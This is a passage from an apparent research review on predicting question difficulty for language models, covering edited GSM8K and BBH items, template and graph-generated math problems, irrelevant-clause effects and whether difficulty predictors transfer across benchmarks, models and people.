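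Two models, Gemini and Astra, then checked each edit in turn. Each solved the new question from scratch and checked that it had a solution, that the intended property had changed, and that the original setting remained. Only edits that passed both models' checks counted, which left 192 of the 500 possible combinations of question and hypothesis on GSM8K and 122 of 400 on BBH-structured.

One edit tests the hypothesis that problems are harder when the solver must track four or more kinds of thing. In the original problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair, and spends $243. The edited version adds three shirts at $15 each, which raises the answer to $288. Another edit reduces the number of things to track. The original problem has four dogs that need to walk an average of 3 miles a day. Three of them need 1, 4 and 3 miles, and the solver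 must find the distance for the fourth. The edited version removes the dog that needs 3 miles, and the answer is still 4 miles.

Estimating the Rasch difficulty of an edited question would take answers from thousands of models. Cui and colleagues instead ran 17 models on the GSM8K edits and 16 on the BBH-structured ones, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and compared plain accuracy. The last column converts the change in average accuracy into Rasch units. These values are somewhat too small, because averaging over strong and weak models shrinks the differences.

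| Questions | Edit | Number of edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits that moved accuracy as expected | Shift in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | 71% | 0.7 |
| GSM8K | Easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | 92% | 1.4 |
| BBH-structured | Harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 78% | 1.0 |
| BBH-structured | Easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | 85% | 1.2 |

For every hypothesis with at least one accepted edit, the edits moved average accuracy in the expected direction. Most models, including the better ones, followed this pattern. On BBH-structured, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat fell from 88% to 37% after edits meant to make the questions harder. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 43% to 94% after edits meant to make the questions easier. The exceptions were models that had solved fewer than 15% of the original questions and so had little accuracy to lose.

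On BBH-structured, questions that gained a property through an edit ended at 36.8% accuracy, the same as questions that had one from the start. The match is looser on GSM8K, where questions that gained a property ended at 29.8%, against 25.6% for those that already had one. Questions that lost a property ended at 57.8%, against 45.0% for those that never had it. The edited and unedited groups involve different mixtures of hypotheses, so they need not match exactly, but a 13-point gap suggests that the easing edits on GSM8K did more than remove one property.

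Cui and colleagues use "success rate" for two different measures. In the table above, it is the share of edits that moved average accuracy in the intended direction. In their breakdown by hypothesis, it is the share of wrong answers after a hardening edit, including answers from models that had also failed the original question. An edit with no effect would have a 55% success rate on GSM8K by this second measure, because the models got 55% of the original questions wrong. The change in accuracy is therefore a better measure of an edit's effect.

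### What else changed

Besides adding a fourth kind of clothing, the shirts raise the number of operations from three multiplications and two additions to four and three. The problem also grows from 45 words to 51 and from six numbers to eight. If a model gets each operation right 95% of the time, going from five operations to seven lowers its chance of success from 77% to 70%, regardless of the number of categories. A comparison edit could add the same operations without a fourth kind of clothing. For example, Mishka could place the same three-item order twice and pay $15 for delivery. If accuracy fell just as much, the number of categories would not be the cause.

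The rewriter may also have made unrequested changes. To make a question easier, it was told to remove or simplify the property, and a model told to simplify one thing may tidy up the rest of the question too. The verifiers checked that the broad setting was unchanged, but a question with clearer wording could still pass that check.

A second problem is that the original and edited questions were not tested in the same run. The answers to the originals came from stored records in RouterEval, while Cui and colleagues tested the edited questions in a new run. If that run used a different prompt or a different rule for reading the final number, accuracy would change even on identical questions. Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, may show this effect, since it solved 19.9% of the hardened GSM8K problems but only 13.5% of the originals.

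The models may also have seen the original questions in training, whereas the edited ones were new. Memorization would raise accuracy only on the originals, making the hardening edits look more harmful and the easing edits less helpful than they were. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat fits this pattern, as its accuracy fell from 22.0% to 2.1% after the hardening edits and rose only 2 points after the easing ones. This is weak evidence of memorization, because a change of prompt could have had the same effect.

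Faulty original questions have the opposite effect, raising accuracy on the edited versions for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. An original question with a wrong reference answer stays in the comparison, but its edited version is kept only if it passes a check by two models that solve it independently. The edit therefore repairs the question as well as changing the property. This may explain part of the overshoot on GSM8K, where Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 9% of the problems they sampled.

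If a researcher picks questions because a model failed them, some of those failures will be due to chance, and the model will do better on a second try even if nobody changes a word. This could have affected Srivatsa and Kochmar's test of adding a note about cents to the macaroni problem, because Llama2-70B had already failed the original. A model that solves the original 40% of the time would have a 40% chance of succeeding on a second attempt without the note. The risk is much smaller for Cui and colleagues, who sampled questions at random and chose the direction of each edit by the question's properties rather than by whether models had failed it.

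A neutral rewrite would address most of these problems. The same rewriter would rephrase each original question and change its names without changing the property being tested, and the new version would go through the same two verifiers and a fresh run. Any change in accuracy would then come from the rewriting, the repair of faulty answers, the new run or the loss of memorized answers, and the researchers could subtract it from the effect of the real edits. Cui and colleagues did not run this control, which would have added about 1,650 answers (50 questions for each of 17 models and 50 for each of 16) to the roughly 5,200 they collected.

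Comparing the hardening and easing edits gives a rough idea of what the control might have found. If any rewrite changes accuracy by the same amount, and adding a property lowers accuracy as much as removing it raises accuracy, then the average of the two changes is the effect of rewriting, and half the difference between them is the effect of the property. On GSM8K, the hardening edits changed accuracy by −15.3 points and the easing edits by +32.2, so the effect of rewriting is about +8 points and the effect of the property is about 24. On BBH-structured, the corresponding figures are about +2 and 26. Adding and removing a property may not have equal effects, however, since the easing edits began with harder questions, on which accuracy had more room to improve.

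Even so, the whole result is hard to explain away, because memory can produce only the losses after hardening, and repaired answers can produce only the gains after easing. The experiment gives good evidence that the edits as a whole changed the difficulty, but much weaker evidence that the property named in each hypothesis was responsible. The evidence is also weaker than the number of edits suggests, because the 141 hardening edits on GSM8K come from at most 50 questions, so many of them share the same original answers.

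### Templates with changeable parts

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by generating questions from scratch, which lets them set a feature directly and put every version through the same test at the same time. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template specifies a range of values for each slot and conditions that the values must meet, such as divisibility, so that the answer is a whole number. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

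Accuracy varied between the sets, although they all required the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. This spread is no wider than chance would produce, although Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3. The best and worst of 50 such sets would usually differ by more than 12 points.

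In *GSM-Symbolic*, which uses 100 templates to make new versions of GSM8K problems, changing only the names left accuracy close to its level on the originals, while changing the numbers lowered it further. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than their average on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest may be because GSM8K questions were in the training data. Długosz and colleagues later traced part of the drop to larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also concede that the drop would not be significant under a different statistical test proposed by Ivanova and colleagues. *GSM-Symbolic* is therefore poor evidence that new names and numbers make a problem much harder. *LPDS* (2026), a test of how well models handle variations in a problem, reuses the 100 templates with longer lists of names and objects but the same number ranges.

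Adding conditions has a far larger effect. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question asks for the price of a 60-minute call ($31). The first extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second clause adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. The table shows the accuracy of six models in percent. In the last column, the extra clause does not affect the answer.

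| Model | One clause removed | Template as it stands | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
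| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The numbers in the longer problems had about as many digits as those in the basic templates, so larger numbers do not explain the fall in accuracy. Adding a second clause reduced the small models' accuracy more than adding the first. Gemma2-9B-it, for example, lost 11 points with the first clause and another 26 with the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues think this supports the idea that models match patterns instead of reasoning, because the number of steps rises only linearly while the losses grow.

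A simpler explanation is that the two clauses require different calculations. In the phone problem, the first adds three arithmetic operations like those already in the problem. The second adds a comparison and a percentage of a total that the solver has to calculate first. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that one clause does not necessarily add one step. The table also shows that the effect varies by model, since two extra clauses lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by about 43 points but did not lower o1-preview's.

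### Clauses that do not matter

According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, a 2023 dataset called GSM-IC had already shown that irrelevant context can make models perform worse. Their own dataset, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

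Adding the irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of every model in the table more than adding two relevant clauses did. On the Rasch scale, GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.1% is about 2.4 units and o1-preview's is about 1.3. The 1.43-unit gap for GSM8K problems with an unused number was only a correlation, but the templates support a causal reading because the models were tested on the same problems with and without the extra clause. The effect is probably larger in GSM-NoOp because its clauses suggest a calculation, whereas an unused number in an ordinary problem may not.

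Showing the models how to solve the problem did not help much. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked solutions to the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between sets for the models in their main comparison, though some weaker models improved a good deal. Eight examples from other problems with irrelevant clauses left Llama-3-8B's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

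Some of the clauses, though not the one in the kiwi problem, are open to another reading. One problem gives the prices of 10 loaves of sourdough and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but the models subtracted it. A person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation, since details in school problems usually matter. Testing people would show how much of the difficulty comes from the wording, but GSM-NoOp has no human scores.

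### Problems built from a graph

A template keeps the structure of the problem it came from, so it cannot be used to test the effect of raising the number of operations from four to twenty. GSM8K also has few long problems, with only 26 in its test set that need exactly eight operations. Researchers have therefore written programs that generate the structure too.

MathGAP, a 2025 generator, builds each word problem from a proof tree, which shows which facts lead to which conclusions. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses two of its problem types. In the linear type, n facts lead to the answer through n − 1 steps, and each step after the first needs the previous result. In the part-whole type, a single step combines all n facts, using n − 1 arithmetic operations. For example, if Ana has 5 apples, Ben has 3 more than Ana, and Cara has 2 more than Ben, finding Cara's apples takes two chained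 additions (5 + 3 + 2 = 10). If Ana has 5, Ben has 3 and Cara has 2, finding the total takes the same two additions in one step. The two types separate the length of the chain from the amount of arithmetic, which usually rise together in GSM8K. The top hypothesis of Cui and colleagues, multistep bookkeeping, is about the chain.

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went further and made the number of operations, the direction of the reasoning and the amount of irrelevant text separate settings. Its program builds a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It picks a quantity to ask about, counts the operations on the shortest route to it, and writes the graph out as a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or awards at film festivals.

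Accuracy fell for all 18 models as the number of operations increased. The table shows results for the hardest type of problem, in which the solver has to infer multiplications and divisions that are not stated in the text.

| Model | Operations at which accuracy first fell below 50% | Operations at which it first fell below 10% | Average accuracy up to 30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | over 130 | 94% |
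| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 30 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 22% |

These figures suggest that each operation becomes less reliable as the problem gets longer, as in the chained GSM8K problems. If GPT-4o had a fixed, independent chance of getting each operation right and solved half of the problems with 18 operations, it would solve 10% of those with 60. Its actual accuracy fell to 10% at 30 operations.

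The decline is closer in shape to the Rasch model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high at first, then dropped sharply and levelled off near zero. An S-shaped curve fitted the results closely for three models of very different strength (R² above 0.98). The Rasch formula gives the same curve if each operation adds a fixed amount to the difficulty, as Fischer assumed, but the amount differs between models. Accuracy fell from 50% to 10% over 12 operations for GPT-4o and over 40 for o3-mini. That fall is 2.2 Rasch units, or about 0.18 units per operation for GPT-4o and 0.05 for o3-mini.

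The generator can also reverse a problem. A forward problem gives the numbers of lions and monkeys in a zoo and asks for the total. A reverse problem gives the total and the number of lions and asks for the number of monkeys. On problems with implied additions and subtractions, 17 of the 18 models did worse in reverse, and the average loss was about six operations' worth of perfect accuracy. With implied multiplications and divisions, 13 of the 18 did worse, and the average loss was about one and a half operations. This agrees with the GSM8K finding that problems requiring backward reasoning are harder, and here both directions had the same number of operations. However, reversing an addition also turns it into a subtraction, so the test changes two things at once.

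The program creates irrelevant text by adding quantities that depend on the real ones but are not needed for the answer, such as a second zoo with twice as many lions as the first. These quantities look exactly like useful facts. The table shows how much accuracy remained as the prompt grew. The score adds up accuracy over all problem lengths, measured in operations, so a model gains one point for each length at which it is always right.

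| Model | No irrelevant text | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Every model lost more than half of its score by 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the four without irrelevant text and the worst at 32,000 tokens, so sensitivity to distraction depends partly on something other than arithmetic skill. The kind of irrelevant text also matters. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues filled the prompt with sentences such as "The sky is blue", a program that first searched for relevant passages could filter them out and did better than Llama-3.1-70B reading the whole prompt, but it could not filter out the extra zoo facts.

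Adding irrelevant text lengthens a problem without changing its operations, so it also separates the effect of reading load from that of the number of operations. The results show that reading load alone affects difficulty, at least when the added text is many times longer than the problem.

The zoo stories contain no unit conversions, ambiguous phrases or facts that the solver must know from experience, so they cannot test these other properties that seem to make GSM8K problems hard. Because of the cost, Zhou, Liu and colleagues did not run any reasoning model with irrelevant text. The newest models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from January 2025, each solved about 94% of the hardest type of problem up to 30 operations. Most GSM8K problems take three or four, so for models of this kind the number of operations alone can no longer explain much of the difficulty in GSM8K.

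## Whether the findings hold from one dataset to another

Problems with more steps are harder in GSM8K, and adding steps to generated problems makes them harder. Neither result guarantees that step count would explain difficulty in another dataset. The weakest claim is that step count is also related to difficulty there. A stronger claim is that its effect has the same direction and about the same size. The strongest is that a predictor trained on GSM8K would work on the new questions without refitting.

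A feature can make problems harder in two datasets but by different amounts, so a predictor trained on one may give wrong estimates for the other. Suppose each extra step adds 0.5 Rasch units of difficulty in one dataset and 0.1 in another. A predictor trained on the first would predict that a ten-step problem is 4 units harder than a two-step one, but in the second dataset the difference is 0.8.

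### Solution steps and answer length

For each of eight datasets, Kordi and colleagues calculated how closely the order of the items by Rasch difficulty matched their order by simple properties, such as the length of the answer in characters. The table shows the correlations they highlight for steps and answer length:

| Dataset | Contents | Feature | Rank correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
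| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition problems | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition problems | Answer length | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level exam questions | Answer length | −0.28 |
| GPQA-Extended | Graduate-level science questions | Answer length | −0.17 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a model must follow | Answer length | −0.14 |
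| MuSR | Puzzles set in long stories | Answer length | −0.13 |

The number of steps accounts for about 24% of the variation in difficulty ranks in GSM8K (0.49²) and less than 1% in MATH. Answer length accounts for about 31% in MATH, where questions with longer answers are harder, and about 8% in MMLU-Pro, where they are easier. Longer solutions go with harder questions in GSM8K and MATH, but not in most of the other datasets in the table.

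Kordi and colleagues call 0.56 the highest correlation in any dataset, but the caption to their full results contradicts this. According to the caption, answer length consistently correlates negatively with difficulty, and the only moderate positive correlations are for number of steps in GSM8K and question length in BBH (0.42). If the 0.56 is right, harder MATH problems have longer solutions but not more steps.

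### How a correlation can change its sign

One explanation for findings that differ between datasets is that the same name covers different features. A step in GSM8K is one arithmetic operation, whereas a line of a MATH solution can be a routine simplification or the idea that solves the problem. "Answer" varies even more. GSM8K and MATH supply worked solutions, whereas an answer in MMLU-Pro is one of the listed options. IFEval has no reference answers, so Kordi and colleagues wrote one correct response for each instruction. A long answer therefore suggests that the solver has a lot to do in GSM8K and MATH, but not in MMLU-Pro.

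A feature may also vary too little in one dataset to show its effect. Suppose each step adds the same difficulty everywhere, but the number of steps is less spread out in the second dataset. If the correlation in the first is r, and the spread in the second is a fraction u of the spread in the first, the expected correlation in the second is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

If the correlation is 0.49, halving the spread in the number of steps lowers it to 0.27, and reducing the spread to a fifth lowers it to 0.11. The same effect per step can therefore look strong in one dataset and negligible in another.

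Reasoning benchmarks differ a lot in the range of demands they cover. According to Zhou and colleagues, a typical GSM8K problem demands level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning, while some demands in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, are around level 4 or even 5. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, solved 90.5% of GSM8K and 13.3% of the hard OlymMATH problems. Quantitative reasoning may explain much of the gap between these two benchmarks but little of the variation in difficulty within GSM8K, if most GSM8K problems are close to level 2.

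A narrow range only shrinks a correlation towards zero, so if the correlation reverses between datasets, something else must differ, such as how the items were chosen. The MATH data contain only problems with the highest difficulty label, level 5. Suppose a problem gets that label when its steps and the insight it requires add up to at least 10 points. A problem with eight steps then needs only 2 points of insight, but one with three steps needs 7. Level 5 problems with few steps therefore tend to need more insight. If models struggle more with insight than with extra steps, they will find these shorter problems harder, even if difficulty rises with the number of steps across all five levels. Data from level 5 alone can't show whether this explains the slightly negative correlation for steps.

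Mixing subjects can also reverse a trend. In this made-up benchmark, three questions ask for a calculation and three ask for a description:

| Type of question | Length of the right answer, in characters | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2 | 1.0 |
| Calculation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Calculation | 6 | 2.0 |
| Description | 40 | −1.0 |
| Description | 60 | −0.5 |
| Description | 80 | 0.0 |

Within each type, questions with longer answers are always harder, so the rank correlation between answer length and difficulty is 1. Over all six questions it is −0.54, because the calculations have shorter answers than the descriptions but are harder. Subtracting the average difficulty of each type (1.5 and −0.5) makes the correlation positive again.

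Something like this may explain the −0.28 correlation in MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from mathematics to the humanities. One of its questions asks for the smallest sample that gives an opinion poll a margin of error of 2.5%. The options are bare numbers such as 1537, and Kordi and colleagues found the question to be among the hardest tenth. Correlations within each subject would show whether such questions produce the negative sign, but they report only one correlation for the whole dataset. Paquin and Jain found that features in the older MMLU relate to difficulty differently in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

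BBH combines many tasks, so its positive correlation of 0.42 between question length and difficulty could arise simply because the tasks with long questions happen to be harder.

A feature's effect is more consistent in direction when the same rubric defines the feature in every dataset. Zhou and colleagues pooled items from 20 benchmarks and, for each of their 18 scales, kept the items on which no other scale had a higher level. Models failed more often at higher levels of every scale except spatial reasoning, and 14 of the 18 correlations were stronger than 0.25 in absolute value. The weakest were for spatial reasoning, modelling other minds, everyday knowledge, and social science and the humanities. Few items in the 20 benchmarks require much of these abilities, so a narrow range of levels may again be part of the reason.

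### Two school mathematics tests

Comparing two tests of the same subject removes some of these problems. *Comparative Analysis on Item Difficulty Predictions Between National and International Assessment Programs*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, compares mathematics questions for grades 4 and 8 from NAEP, which monitors student achievement in the United States, and TIMSS, an international study. The NAEP questions date from 2017 and 2022, and the TIMSS questions from 2015 and 2019.

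The researchers use GPT-4.1 to extract the same features from both sets, including the number of unknowns, the number of computation steps, the type of equation and whether the question has a real-world setting. They then use five machine-learning methods to predict which of five difficulty levels a question belongs to, and ask whether the same features are important in both programs. The abstract reports only what they expect to find, which is that the features will predict difficulty with moderate to high accuracy and that the reasoning features shared by the two programs will work well in both.

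The researchers report an extended accuracy that takes near misses into account. If it counts a prediction one level off as correct, random guessing would score 52% on five equally common levels, and always choosing the middle level would score 60%. The two programs test different students, who may have learned the topics in a different order, so a feature could matter more in TIMSS because of who took the test, even if the questions were equivalent.

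### Predicting answers on benchmarks left out of training

Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether predictors work on benchmarks they have not seen. Their 16,108 items come from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks, and 15 models answered them. For each model, they trained three predictors of whether it would get an item right:

- a random forest that uses 19 features, namely the 18 demand levels and the unguessability score;
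- a random forest that uses the average of the GloVe vectors of the words in the question (GloVe is an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers);
- the open model Llama-3.1-8B, with further training on the text of the questions.

In the easiest setting, they trained on nine tenths of the items and tested on the rest, so the predictors had already seen other items from every benchmark. Then they withheld entire tasks from training, although other tasks from the same benchmark could remain. Finally, they withheld entire benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

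| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GloVe vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with further training | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The trained Llama model predicted as well as the demand levels on familiar benchmarks, but its score fell by 0.15 on unseen ones, compared with 0.09 for the demand levels. The GloVe predictor did no better than guessing on unseen benchmarks. The predicted chances of success also became less accurate. With demand levels, they differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar benchmarks and 4 on unseen ones. For the Llama and GloVe predictors, the difference on unseen benchmarks was 11 to 12 points.

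Zhou and colleagues give two explanations for the drop in their 2025 preprint. First, the benchmarks cover different parts of the range of demands, with little overlap in some cases, so withholding one, such as the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, can leave the predictor with no similar training items. Second, they had too few very hard items to challenge the strongest models, which still succeeded fairly often at level 5. The results for individual models fit this explanation. When the predictor used demand levels, its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar benchmarks to 0.83 on unseen ones, but for o1, which solved 84% of all the items, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

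The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 reports the same scores for the demand-based predictor. Zhou and colleagues describe the decrease on unseen benchmarks as only slightly greater than the decrease on unseen tasks, although it is about three times as large (0.09 against 0.03). The main text no longer gives the two explanations. In it, they suggest that predictions would improve with better raters and with more benchmarks whose items each depend on only a few abilities.

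### What the scores on unseen benchmarks measure

A predictor can reach a high AUROC over many benchmarks without telling easy questions from hard ones within a benchmark. In the *Nature* article, GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% on ChemLLMBench to 99% on Date Arithmetic. If the 20 benchmarks had equal numbers of items, a predictor that used only GPT-4o's average accuracy on each benchmark would reach an AUROC of about 0.81. The demand-based predictor reached 0.88 and the GloVe predictor 0.85, so much of their success on familiar benchmarks may come from identifying which benchmark a question belongs to.

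This would also explain why a predictor can do worse than guessing once that knowledge is gone. Suppose a model solves 90% of one benchmark, 60% of another and 30% of a third, each with 100 items. A predictor that cannot tell items apart gives every item in a withheld benchmark the average accuracy of the other two. It predicts 45% for the easiest benchmark, 60% for the middle one and 75% for the hardest. Pooling the 300 predictions gives an AUROC of 0.22, because the predictor ranks the hardest benchmark as the easiest. If Zhou and colleagues pooled their predictions similarly, the 0.48 for GloVe vectors may partly reflect this effect, and the 0.75 for demand levels is more impressive than it looks.

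The same pooling makes the AUROC of 0.75 harder to interpret. Some of that score probably comes from ranking whole benchmarks correctly, for example by rating olympiad problems as needing more logical reasoning than date arithmetic. This helps predict how a model will do on a new benchmark, but measuring how well the predictions identify the hard questions within that benchmark would require a separate AUROC for each withheld benchmark.

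### How many features carry over

Zhou and colleagues also trained the random forest on smaller sets of features. The three "extraneous" features in the table are atypicality, volume and unguessability, which describe how unusual a question is, how much work it takes and how easily it can be guessed.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
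| 11 broader features, which merge related scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The 6 most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| The 3 extraneous features | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Cutting the features from 19 to 6 lowers the predictors' score by 0.028 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.005 on unseen ones. The other 13 seem to add information mostly specific to the benchmarks in the training data. The six are unguessability, knowledge of formal science, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. The result may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the six from predictors trained on all 20 benchmarks, including those they later withheld.

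When Zhou and colleagues added features one at a time, starting with the most important, the scores on unseen tasks and benchmarks stopped improving after about eight features. They suggest overfitting as a possible reason, and add that the best features may differ between benchmarks. The most important features in one collection of benchmarks are therefore a weak guide to which features will matter in another.

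The three extraneous features do much worse, but their score of 0.644 is still well above guessing. These features have little to do with reasoning, so a predictor can work on a new benchmark partly because it has learned how test makers format their questions. For example, multiple-choice questions are easier to guess on any benchmark.

Simpler descriptions also come fairly close to the demand levels. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and classify it in other ways, including by its level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating them. The best combinations scored 0.765 on familiar benchmarks, 0.748 on unseen tasks and 0.711 on unseen benchmarks. (The captions for the last two sets of results appear to be swapped, judging by the scores they give for the demand levels.) The demand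 levels scored 0.07 higher on familiar benchmarks and about 0.04 higher on unseen benchmarks. Their main advantage over an overall rating is that they also indicate why an item is hard.

### What the three lists of hypotheses have in common

Cui and colleagues generated, fitted and tested their hypotheses separately for each benchmark. A hypothesis's success on new GSM8K problems is not evidence that it holds for other word problems, because the new problems could come from the same writers and follow the same conventions as the ones used to fit it.

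Their lists of the top five hypotheses have no entry in common, but one theme appears in all three. Questions are harder when the solver has to work out something in between and then use it:

| Benchmark | Hypothesis | Gap in difficulty | Cohen's d | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Intermediate results go into later calculations | 1.50 | 0.90 | 51% |
| BBH-structured | The position asked for depends on the whole order | 1.35 | 1.26 | 17% |
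| WinoGrande | The answer depends on an unstated intermediate cause | 0.92 | 0.56 | 26% |

The direction is the same in all three, and the effect is medium or large by Cohen's d.

The similarity may lie partly in the wording. A single hypothesis, such as "the solver needs an intermediate result", could cover all three properties, but it would probably predict much less. The GSM8K hypothesis about intermediate values that the question does not ask for is almost as general. It was true of 94% of the problems and predicted almost nothing. A hypothesis broad enough to fit every benchmark can be true of nearly every question in one of them, so it can't separate the easy questions from the hard ones there.

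The narrower hypotheses, such as whether a question involves adding up time intervals or ordering at least five entities, describe a good deal about one benchmark but almost nothing about the others. No WinoGrande question requires putting five objects in order, so the weight this property has on BBH-structured would not help predict difficulty on WinoGrande.

### What a test across datasets would need

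The first requirement is a suitable way of scoring, because difficulties from separate fits are not on a common scale. Suppose a predictor trained on GSM8K estimated every difference between two WinoGrande questions perfectly but kept the GSM8K average. Every prediction would be 1.83 units too high. WinoGrande difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.67, so

R² = 1 − 1.83² / 1.67² ≈ −0.20

A difficulty predictor could rank every question correctly and still appear to do worse than no predictor at all. Researchers could avoid this by scoring only the ranking, with a rank correlation. To test the predicted difficulty values as well, they would need to fit the predictor to both benchmarks together.

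The features also have to mean the same thing in both datasets. One judge would mark every question for the same hypotheses, using the same kinds of information. WinoGrande has no worked solutions, so the researchers would have to hide GSM8K's from the judge, which would probably make its marks on GSM8K somewhat less accurate. They would also have to reword the WinoGrande hypotheses that refer to "the harder question".

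Testing whether a feature's weight carries over from one dataset to another requires enough questions with and without the feature in both. If the feature is rare in one dataset, as setting up an equation is in GSM8K, its weight there is uncertain, and it could fail to carry over for that reason rather than because the datasets really differ.

Researchers would then compare the predictor with one trained on the second dataset using the same features. If a predictor trained on GSM8K ranked MATH problems poorly, this would be evidence of poor transfer only if a predictor trained on MATH did much better. If both did poorly, the problem would be the features rather than the transfer. It would make sense to start with two mathematics datasets, because a failure to transfer between GSM8K and WinoGrande would be unsurprising.

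Editing questions could test whether a property has the same causal effect on difficulty across datasets. Researchers would add one intermediate result to questions from several benchmarks, run the same models on the original and edited versions, and compare the drops in performance in Rasch units. Cui and colleagues' edits cannot show whether any one property has the same effect in GSM8K and BBH-structured, because the hypotheses and some of the models differed between the two.

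## Whether the findings hold for other models and for people

A feature that makes questions hard for one solver may not make them hard for another. Most of the difficulty estimates discussed so far come from open models released between 2023 and early 2025. Today's leading models are much stronger, and people may struggle with different questions.

### Stronger models

By January 2025, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made only one or two errors on the 274 GSM8K problems that Vendrow and colleagues kept. So few errors make it difficult to test whether the old features still matter.

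Under the Rasch model, the effect of a feature that makes problems harder becomes more difficult to detect as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. In GSM8K, problems that need multistep bookkeeping are 1.5 units harder than the others. If they lie 0.75 units above the average difficulty and the others 0.75 below it, a model that solves an average problem half the time solves 32% of the bookkeeping problems and 68% of the others, a gap of 36 points. A model that solves an average problem 99% of the time solves 97.9% and 99.5%, a gap of 1.6 points, although the difference in difficulty is still 1.5 units.

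On the 1,319 test problems, the stronger model would make about 14 errors on bookkeeping problems and 3 on the rest. If about 13 problems also have a wrong reference answer, as the 1% coverage in the test by Cui and colleagues suggests, more than 40% of its recorded errors would come from those answers and not from its mathematics. Faulty reference answers explained about 4% of the variance in difficulty for the older pool.

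Some evidence suggests that the order of difficulty is similar across models. Ding and colleagues tested six leading models of early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, neither of which was on the leaderboard used to estimate difficulty. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as estimated difficulty rose, most gradually for Claude 3 Opus and most steeply for Qwen1.5-110B.

Kordi and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and both did worse on harder questions. They sorted each dataset's questions by Rasch difficulty into ten equal groups and compared the averages. This is a fairly weak test, because the averages would tend to fall from the easiest group to the hardest even if the original order of difficulty and the order for the Qwen3 models had a correlation of only 0.5.

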